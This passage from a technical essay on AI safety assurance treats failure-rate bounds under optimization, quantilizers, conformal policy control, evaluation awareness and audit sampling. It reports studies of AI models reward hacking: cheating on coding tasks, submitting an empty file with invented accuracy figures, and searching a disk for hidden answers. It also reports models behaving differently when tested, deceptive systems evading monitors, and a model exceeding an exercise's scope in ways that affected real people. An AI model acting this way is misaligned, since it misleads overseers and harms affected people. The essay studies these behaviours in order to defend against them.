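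The upgraded assistant is an optimizing system, meaning it searches for high-scoring actions. (A high score is good here, unlike in conformal prediction.) The search can happen at runtime, as in this example, or during training, when reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely. In both cases the developer has tested actions from a reference distribution P but deploys a system whose actions follow an optimized distribution Q. If E is the set of actions that count as failures, the tests bound P(E), but the failure rate in deployment is Q(E).

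### Three bounds on the rise

The simplest bound applies when no action is more than β times as likely under Q as under P, so that the likelihood ratio never exceeds β. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing actions gives

Q(E) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ β · P(a) = β · P(E).

With β = 100, a failure rate of one in 10,000 can rise to at most 1%. The derivation doesn't use any facts about E, so the bound holds for every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of.

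A second bound applies when the system draws n independent actions from P and picks the one with the highest score. The chosen action can be a failure only if at least one of the n draws is, so

Q(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(E))ⁿ ≤ n · P(E).

For P(E) = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, the middle expression is 9.5% and the one on the right is 10%. The same arithmetic applies to the attacker who ran 60 prompts through a private copy of a guardrail and sent the best one. Best-of-n selection also satisfies the first bound with β = n, since an action can be selected only if it appears in one of the n draws.

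Developers who use reinforcement learning rarely limit the likelihood ratio of every action. They more often limit or penalise the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(a)/P(a)) over actions drawn from Q, measured in nats. Suppose this divergence is at most K, and write q for Q(E) and p for P(E). Sorting all actions into just two groups, failures and the rest, cannot increase the divergence, so

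K ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The part q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is never below −ln 2, and the part −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2, which gives the third bound:

Q(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/P(E)).

With a limit of 10 nats, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to about 77% by this formula. Solving the preceding inequality exactly gives 76%, so the formula is close to the true maximum.

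A KL limit is far weaker than a limit on the ratio Q(a)/P(a). If ln(Q(a)/P(a)) were at most 10 for every action, no action could become more than about 22,000 times as likely, and a one-in-a-million failure would happen at most 2.2% of the time. When only the average is limited to 10, the failure can become about 760,000 times as likely, because the other actions become less likely and bring the average down. Making the failure rarer in testing also helps little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of P(E). Reducing P(E) from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the bound only from 77% to 52%.

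It therefore helps to know how a system was optimized as well as how far it moved from its original distribution. Picking the best of 1,000 draws produces a KL divergence of ln 1000 − 999/1000, or about 5.9 nats, if no scores tie. Given only that divergence, a failure rate of one in 10,000 could rise to roughly 70%, but knowing the procedure lets us rule out anything above 9.5%.

### When the rise reaches its limit

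The more the objective rewards failures, the closer Q(E) comes to these limits. If every failure outscores every other action, best-of-n picks a failure whenever it draws one, and the second bound is exact. If scores are unrelated to failure, the failure rate stays at P(E). If failures always score lowest, the system picks one only when all n draws are failures, so the search lowers the failure rate.

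With a pass-or-fail objective, the difficulty of the task matters too. Suppose a model passes a coding task's tests by cheating in 1% of its attempts, and the system keeps only attempts that pass. If the model also solves the task honestly in 90% of attempts, about 1% of the passing attempts are cheats. That share rises to half if the model solves the task honestly in 1% of attempts, and to 91% if it does so in 0.1%. The model cheats at the same rate in all three cases, but selection makes cheating the usual result on the hardest task.

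A developer can avoid the problem by testing the system after optimization. If requests keep coming from the same source, a fixed best-of-1,000 procedure's test outputs are exchangeable with its later outputs, and a coverage guarantee applies in full. This doesn't work when the system keeps learning after the test, when testing the optimized system would be dangerous, or when the system recognises the test and behaves differently.

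Some optimized rules stay within the tested distribution. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) consider a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximized the average outcome would treat everyone. Their method treats a person only if a conformal p-value for the hypothesis that the treatment would harm them is at most α. With data from a randomized experiment, this keeps the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed at or below α. Searching for a good rule doesn't invalidate this bound, because the rule doesn't affect who arrives next and the experiment has already tried both available actions. An agent that can invent new actions can affect which cases it faces next and can take actions that no experiment has tried.

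### Trained systems that exploit their objectives

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the intended task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as searching a service log, that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. A program the models couldn't access recomputed the correct answers, and fixed rules flagged shortcuts in the run logs. In one job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty one with invented accuracy figures.

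The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. It does show that a failure rate measured on one model can be wrong by a factor of 23 for a closely related one. By the KL calculation above, a divergence of about 0.3 nats is enough to allow a rise of that size.

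Thaman also removed many opportunities to cheat, for example by hiding a folder of grading data that the models could read. This lowered exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, and the models completed as many tasks as before. Fixing a known flaw in the objective may therefore reduce performance less than limiting how hard the system optimizes. But some models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions.

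In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The models had to fix 20 problems in three large open-source projects, with three runs per problem. The real fixes are public in later versions of the code, so Gui removed those versions from the project history and blocked network access so that the models could not look them up.

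Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project history for later changes, then the raw storage beneath that history, and then the rest of the disk. They rarely did this on the easier problems. Gui attributes the searches to training environments that left answers within reach, so looking for them earned reward.

These results don't give a rate for everyday use, because Gui chose problems hard enough to provoke cheating. Some of the commands Gui counted, such as listing installed packages, could also be part of honest work on a software build. Gui also did not train any models, so the results can't confirm where the behaviour came from. Still, selection on a pass-or-fail reward would produce this pattern.

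### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the first bound into a proposal for safer AI. In a standard model, an ideal agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

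Each action in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/q. The expected value of any nonnegative cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, states that a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and one choosing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that limits costs in this way achieves higher expected utility.

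The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the costs are. MIRI's example is a system that must make money on the stock market, with a utility function that ignores the damage from a crash. If human traders would cause a crash with one action in a million, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% of their actions would cause one with at most one action in 10,000.

Quantilization works only if serious failures are rare in the base distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for familiar tasks, but it is less reassuring when the base distribution is a language model whose rare actions nobody has examined.

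Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the first bound suggests one reason. Suppose harm requires ten particular steps in a row, and a person takes each one a tenth of the time. A person would take all ten about once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% at every step takes all ten every time if its utility function ranks those steps highest. It makes each step at most 10 times as likely as a person would, but it makes the whole sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. The designer could apply the limit of 10 to whole ten-step plans, but each step could then become only about 1.26 times as likely on average.

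### Catastrophic Goodhart

Most developers rely on KL penalties instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements, then train a language model to earn high reward while penalising its KL divergence from the base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true utility and X is the error.

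How optimization affects an average-case bound depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the base model almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

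For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, so one in a billion outputs has a reward above 1,000. Raising that share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original policy. Raising the share of rewards above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the reward had a light tail, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, raising either share to the same level would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

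If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true utility is not, such a policy can have enormous reward but no more true utility than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is that optimization achieves nothing useful. Whether it also causes a catastrophic failure depends on what the highly rewarded outputs do.

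If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for a system that picks at random among outputs above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. With heavy-tailed, independent errors, a stricter threshold eventually brings the average true utility back to that of the base distribution. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds, but loosens as the threshold rises, while the benefit disappears.

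Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. The rewards of ordinary generated text looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward, but the best one was very improbable under the base model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is some evidence that those models didn't have the problem, but it isn't strong evidence about current models, and a better search might have found more extreme rewards.

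Light tails alone are also not enough, because errors are probably not independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of utility, but occur only in mediocre outputs. The highest rewards then go to mediocre outputs with large errors. The coding exploits described earlier can also occur without heavy tails. A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so it can't be heavy-tailed, but cheating is correlated with passing, so selecting for passing also selects for cheating.

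### Conformal policy control

Nobody knows in advance which value of a quantilizer's fraction q, or which strength of KL penalty, gives an acceptable failure rate. Trying many settings and keeping the safest-looking one introduces a selection effect. Suppose 20 versions of a system each fail 5% of the time, and a developer tests each on 100 separate cases. The probability that at least one version fails no more than once is about 53%, and the developer may then deploy it believing its failure rate is 1% or less.

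*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest constructive answer. It starts with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and an untested optimized policy π. Both are probability distributions over actions, and the loss lies between 0 and a known maximum B. The method deploys a clipped policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of π(a) and β · π₀(a). The clipped policy behaves like the safe policy when β is small and like the optimized one when β is large.

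1. Run the safe policy and record the loss from each action. Use some of the records to train the optimized policy and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Start with a β so small that the clipped policy is the same as the safe one.
3. Weight each calibration action by its probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.
4. Add an imaginary new case that has loss B and the largest weight any action could have. Compute the weighted average loss.
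5. If this average is at most α, increase β and return to step 3. At the first β that fails, stop and keep the previous one.
6. In use, draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability β · π₀(a)/π(a), or with certainty if that exceeds 1. After a rejection, draw again.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of weighted conformal prediction. Here the change in distribution comes from the system's own policy, so the developer can calculate the likelihood ratios instead of estimating them. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

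α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures the average relative change in the chosen β when one case in the data is replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The exact guarantee therefore depends on a stability figure that the developer doesn't automatically know.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds of improvement. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of actions. The sample may miss the rare action with the highest likelihood ratio, which is a weakness against a strong optimizer.

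### Three experiments

The first experiment tested a related method that chooses a filter's threshold instead of a policy. The filter removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. This share can go up or down as the filter gets stricter, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. For each of 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss over 25 random splits of the data was at or below the target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two rival methods.

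The second experiment used policy control to choose which records a learning program should collect next. The three datasets covered the movement of a robot arm, the noise from aircraft wings and the use of medical services. The program began with 48 records and added ten, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. Prinster and colleagues labelled some records, mostly unusual ones, as off limits, so favouring uncertain records made violations more likely. With α = 0.2, policy control kept the violation rate at the target while the program's predictions improved, in some cases more than they did without any control.

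In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence unusable. The model was trained for higher scores over 20 rounds, and without control the share of unusable sequences quickly rose above 80%. Policy control kept the share in line with the chosen α, and α values above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

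The last two experiments test the method under optimization, which random splits cannot do, because the system's own choices changed the data. However, the failures were harmless and the tolerances were loose. An error level of 0.6 is reasonable when a failure wastes one evaluation on a computer, but success at that level is little evidence that the method would work at a tolerance of one in a million.

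### Whether the assumptions hold for a capable agent

The first assumption is that a safe policy is available, with an expected loss of at most α. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing system qualifies if its risk is acceptable, and for many products an earlier version with a long record would do. But the safe policy must also give some probability to every action the new policy might take. A policy that refuses every request is safe in many settings, but it provides no data about any other action. For a new kind of task, there may be no policy that is both known to be safe and varied enough to learn from.

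The second is that the developer can calculate the probability of each action. A language model provides a probability for each token, so developers with access to the model can do this. It is harder for an agent that reasons before it acts, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same action, and nobody can add up all their probabilities. The developer can treat the reasoning as part of the action, but the ratios then have to cover much longer sequences.

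The environment must also be stationary, meaning that the same situations keep occurring and actions keep having the same consequences. The method allows the agent's policy to change, but not its environment. A coding agent's edits change the project it will work on later, and users may give it harder jobs once it improves. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the situations may require recalibration. Counting a whole project as one case would include the agent's effects on its later work, but the sequences would again be longer.

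Finally, the loss must be bounded and measurable. The imaginary case in step 4 has the maximum loss B, so a very large B makes almost any departure from the safe policy unacceptable. If the measurement is flawed, a reward hack counts as a success in the calibration data. The limit on the likelihood ratio still offers some protection, for the same reason a quantilizer does. If the clipped policy makes no action more than 26 times as likely as before, the rate of an unnoticed failure can rise from one in a million to at most 26 in a million. This seems the best argument for the method, since the protection doesn't depend on anyone having recognised the failure.

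### What a small ratio costs

A tighter limit also reduces the improvements that optimization was meant to bring. Suppose the safe policy takes new kinds of action 1% of the time, and the optimized policy takes them 90% of the time. Suppose also that a tenth of the new actions are failures and none of the familiar ones are. The table shows the effect of lowering β.

| β | Share of new actions | Largest ratio to the safe policy | Failure rate |
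|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 | 0.1% |

The true ratio can be much larger than β. At β = 10, the clipped probabilities add up to only 0.2, and dividing them by 0.2 so that they add up to 1 makes the new actions 50 times as likely as under the safe policy. The first bound should use this larger ratio when it is applied to a clipped policy.

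With unlimited data and a tolerance of 5%, the developer could choose β = 10 and take new actions half the time. But 1,000 calibration actions from the safe policy would include only about ten new ones, and about one of those would be a failure. With the imaginary worst case from step 4 included, the weighted average stays within 5% only if the largest ratio is at most about 26. New actions then make up about a quarter of the total, so the shortage of data removes half of the remaining benefit.

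A limit on how much more likely optimization can make an action quickly becomes more restrictive as the action gets longer. If an optimized language model makes each token of an output just 1% more likely than the safe model does, an output of 1,000 tokens becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Keeping the ratio for the whole output below 26 would limit the average increase to about 0.3% per token. A plan that the safe model would produce once in a billion attempts could then appear at most once in about 38 million, however useful it was.

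## Systems that act differently when tested

Testing a system before release helps only if the system acts the same way afterwards. Some diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road, because their software responded to the conditions of the test. If an AI system did something similar, its test results would say little about its behaviour in use. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

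1. A guarantee rests on the test cases that the developer observed.
2. The system can tell test cases from real ones.
3. Its behaviour depends on that difference.
4. So the test results do not bound how often it fails in use.

The argument doesn't require an intention to deceive. A model that had merely learned to be more careful with prompts that look like exam questions would satisfy premises 2 and 3.

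### Two systems with the same test record

Suppose system A fails on one case in 1,000, wherever the case comes from. System B behaves exactly like A on every test case but fails on one real case in 20. Let T be the complete record of the testing, with every input, output and score. T has the same probability distribution for both systems. The developer's verdict depends only on T, and perhaps on some random choices of the developer's own, so for every possible verdict

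P(verdict | A) = P(verdict | B).

A procedure that approves A 95% of the time therefore approves B 95% of the time. This argument doesn't depend on the number of tests, so a million tests distinguish the two systems no better than ten. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results also have the same distribution for both systems.

Conformal prediction cannot correct for a system that acts differently when tested. Scores on further test cases would fall at or below its threshold at the guaranteed rate, but scores on real cases could all lie above it. Reweighting the test cases by a likelihood ratio also fails if none of them has the feature that marks a case as real.

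Tests still rule out systems that fail as often when tested as they do in use. Suppose a developer initially gives a system a 90% chance of never failing, a 9% chance of failing on one case in 20 both in tests and in use, and a 1% chance of failing only in use. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability of the second possibility is close to zero, but that of the third has risen slightly, to 1.1%. To lower that probability, the developer needs other evidence, such as evidence about the system's training or internal workings.

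Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how many failures this gap can allow. Suppose that approval is final and permits H uses that nobody inspects, and that the evaluator approves a sound system with probability at least 1 − γ. A sound system fails at rate p. A system with the same test record that fails at a higher rate v after approval then causes, on average, at least

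H · (v − p) · (1 − γ)

more failures than the sound one. For A and B, with 10,000 uninspected uses and γ = 0.05, that is about 466 extra failures. The bound holds for every evaluator that approves sound systems this often, so no better test can reduce it.

Singh's theorem concerns an outside attacker who interferes with a system, but the calculation applies equally to B because it requires only matching test records and different failure rates afterwards. The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't give the probability that any particular system resembles B, which depends on the second and third premises.

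### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from and turned the answers into a score. They computed the AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

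The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues also summarise a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of the nine models it tested reached 0.83 overall. On transcripts in which a model acted as an agent, the best result was 0.95.

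Some of this could reflect the choice of transcripts. Coding sessions and other agent tasks made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations. However, a rule that called every chat a test and every agent task real would score only about 0.60, so the models must have used other clues. A harder problem is that the real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one developer's traffic. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not otherwise consider the question. They treat their figures as an upper limit on awareness, assuming the models answered honestly, but did not test that assumption.

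An AUROC of 0.89 is a serious problem for a coverage guarantee. If two distributions are at total variation distance d, no score can separate them with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.89, taken at face value, requires a distance of at least 0.53. For α = 0.1, the upper bound of α + d on the miss rate in use would then be at least 63%. The bound would be this weak even if the models never reacted to tests, because d measures only how different the two sets of transcripts are.

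A model may recognize a test without showing it in what it writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other announced an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two in each model's internal representation gave them a direction along which they could score new prompts. At the best layer of each model, the score separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

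The six models almost never mentioned this distinction. Each answered 1,000 of the honesty questions three times, and at least 93.9% of its responses showed no sign of test awareness. Across prompts, the internal score's correlation with visible awareness was below 0.19, roughly what a random direction would produce. The internal score may partly track differences in style between chats and benchmark questions. Even so, a developer can't discard the tests in which a model mentions testing and assume that the model didn't recognise the rest as tests.

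Developers can also try to make premise 2 false by building better tests. Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, reports making some that were indistinguishable from production data. Ivanov also points out that a model can always suspect it is being tested without making the results misleading. The results mislead only if its suspicion and resulting behaviour differ between tests and real use.

Li and colleagues describe another method, proposed by Marcus Williams and colleagues in 2025, which deletes the last response in a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. If the conversation is a single question and the traffic is stable, the new model's answer is exchangeable with its answers to future questions. In longer conversations, another model wrote the earlier responses, and Li and colleagues found that its style still affected the scores after they had regenerated up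 to nine messages.

Agents are harder to test in this way, because replaying a task that involves sending email or moving money requires a simulated mailbox or bank. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The comparison is informative about ordinary coding work, but it can bound Astra's failure rate in use only to the extent that Astra behaves the same way in the simulation as in real use.

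### How much recognition changes behaviour

The third premise has less evidence behind it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

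A developer with a 10% limit would have approved Fable 5.2 on the second figure and rejected it on the first. But this was one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also told the model it was being tested, so the experiment measured how the model reacts to a test, not whether it can recognise one. The 34% isn't a rate for real use either, since those runs were tests too.

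Other findings are mixed. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem altered models' internal awareness of tests. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

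A high rate of evaluation awareness doesn't show how awareness changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts from automated audits had a high awareness score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A high score means that the model's internal state represented the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

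Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences, in which case the tests overstate the failure rate in use. But tests can have consequences, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

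Even a modest effect can invalidate a strict bound, because any difference between tests and use adds to α. Some evaluators have declined to rely on tests that a model recognised. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model had often stated that it was in a test and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. Such caution seems right when nobody has measured the effect, because a low failure rate in recognised tests may be accurate but can't serve as an upper limit.

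### Random audits of real use

The first premise may be the easiest to make false, because a guarantee doesn't have to rest on test cases. A developer can let the system handle real cases, keep full records, and later pick some of the cases at random for reviewers to label. Because these cases are picked after the system has acted, it cannot have treated them differently from the others.

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations in a month. Reviewers label a random sample of 999 and find four failures. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.9%, or roughly 900 failures that month. Because the sample is random, the audited conversations are exchangeable with the rest of that month's. The limit therefore holds even if attackers adapted, users changed or the system learned during the month, which no test before release can guarantee.

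The limit applies only to the month the reviewers sampled. Extending it to the next month assumes that the two months are similar, and a system that behaved well only during audits would violate this assumption. Singh notes that continued observation changes the theorem's premises, because later uses no longer go uninspected. The developer must keep sampling for as long as the guarantee is supposed to hold.

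Audits also need reviewers who can recognise a failure from the record. If they catch only half of all failures, the limit in the example doubles to about 1.8%. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, the audit sets no limit on how often it happens. This is another form of the problem of A and B, because two systems can leave records that look the same to every reviewer while only one of them does harm.

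Automated monitors can check far more cases than people can. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour. But monitors can mislabel cases, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. To estimate how much misaligned behaviour a monitor misses, people would have to check a random sample of the cases it didn't flag.

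Even a perfect audit finds failures only after they happen. If reviewers sample 1% of cases, there is a slightly better than even chance that they have seen none of the first 68 failures. That delay may be acceptable for faulty code or wrong answers, which the developer can correct once the audit finds them. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, an audit can reveal what happened and perhaps prevent a repetition, but it can't restore the data.

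Running the same random check before actions take effect wouldn't solve this, because reviewing 1% of deletions in advance stops at most 1% of the harmful ones. A person or an automated system would have to check every irreversible action before it took effect, and safety would then depend on how often that check failed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action.

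### Mistakes that a deceptive system would make

If a system could do something irreversible, its developer would want to detect any deception before release. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason to think this is possible. A harmful system that pretends to be harmless must judge whether each case is a test, and it will probably mistake some tests for real use and misbehave in them. Its test record would then not have exactly the same distribution as a harmless system's, so the proof about A and B would no longer apply.

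The chance that testing catches such a system depends on how well the system tells tests from real use and how often it misbehaves. Suppose it separates the two with an AUROC of 0.89, its scores for each follow bell curves of equal width, and it misbehaves on the cases that look most real. If it misbehaved in half of real cases, it would misbehave in about 4% of tests, and 100 independent tests would almost certainly include an example. If it misbehaved in only 1% of real cases, the rate in tests would be about one in 40,000. Ordinary testing would probably miss that, and a system that was better at recognising tests would misbehave in even fewer of them.

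The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, therefore wants to estimate such probabilities from the structure of the network instead of waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. Even a rough estimate might distinguish a deceptive system from a harmless one. Catastrophic actions are usually complicated, so a harmless system would almost never take one by accident, but a deceptive system would sometimes take one on purpose. At the time of writing, however, the group's methods had not outperformed existing sampling techniques.

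The proposal also needs a program that detects catastrophic actions. The group suggests giving a weaker, trusted AI system extra time to examine each action and question the stronger system about it. A detector that catches such actions only occasionally could still reveal a difference between harmless and deceptive systems. But if it has no chance of catching some of them, and a deceptive system can identify which ones, that system could appear harmless in every estimate. The estimates also can't distinguish a harmless system from a deceptive one if the harmless system triggers false alarms more often than the deceptive one makes mistakes.

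Finally, the estimate has to use the right distribution of inputs. A deceptive system might expect a particular opportunity that the testers don't know about or can't reproduce. Its probability of acting catastrophically could be negligible on the testers' inputs but close to 1 when the opportunity arrives. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build estimates that incorporate whatever the system has learned about its future inputs, but nobody has a method for this yet.

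## How much testing a rare failure needs

Coverage guarantees apply in full when a system behaves the same way in tests as in use and test cases come from the same distribution as real ones. Even then, tests can miss a very rare failure. A failure that happens once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests. To rule it out, a developer must either run far more tests or make an extra assumption about how rare failures relate to behaviour that is easier to observe.

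### The smallest useful sample

Split conformal prediction has a threshold only if k, which is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, is at most the number of calibration cases, n. This requires

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The minimum is only nine cases at α = 0.1, but it is 999,999 at an error level of one in a million.

With exactly 999,999 cases, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the miss rate of one in a million is an average over calibration sets. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the miss rate for a single calibration set of n cases exceeds x with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. About 37% of calibration sets would give a miss rate above one in a million.

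A developer who wants confidence in one particular system can use the Clopper–Pearson limit. If a system fails at rate p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit after n tests without a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, three million tests without a failure put the failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the developer needs about 4.6 million such tests. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests for 95% confidence.

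These numbers hold only if someone judges every outcome correctly. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Three million tests of a perfectly safe system would then produce about 300 false alarms, and people would have to check each one before recording zero failures.

For conformal risk control, the required sample also depends on how much harm one failure can do. If the calibration cases show no loss at all, the condition from the first section reduces to B/(n + 1) ≤ α, or

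n ≥ B/α − 1.

Suppose an assistant makes payments for a company and could lose up to $1,000,000 on any one of them. The company wants an expected loss of at most one cent per payment, so B = 1,000,000 and α = 0.01. It needs 99,999,999 calibration payments, or about 100 million, with no loss on any of them. If one payment lost the full $1,000,000, the company would need about 200 million.

A better formula could not reduce this number by much. Suppose one assistant never loses money and another loses $1,000,000 on one payment in 50 million, for an expected loss of two cents per payment. The second assistant has a 98% chance of getting through a million test payments without a loss. A method that uses only these test results can't reliably approve the first assistant without usually approving the second.

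The company can reduce B instead. If its bank refuses any payment above $1,000, the assistant can lose at most that much at a time, and the required number falls to 99,999. The guarantee then depends on the bank enforcing its limit, which is much easier to check than the behaviour of a neural network.

### From a rate to a total

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If each of N uses fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is N × p. A failure rate of one in a million therefore produces an expected 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

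| Failure rate | Tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 20 billion | 60 billion | 0.05 |

The expected total is correct even if failures depend on one another, but the chance of at least one failure is harder to calculate. If failures are independent, an expected total of one gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, and an expected total of 0.05 gives about 5%. To show by testing that the chance of any failure in a billion uses is no more than about 5%, the developer would need 60 times as many tests as uses.

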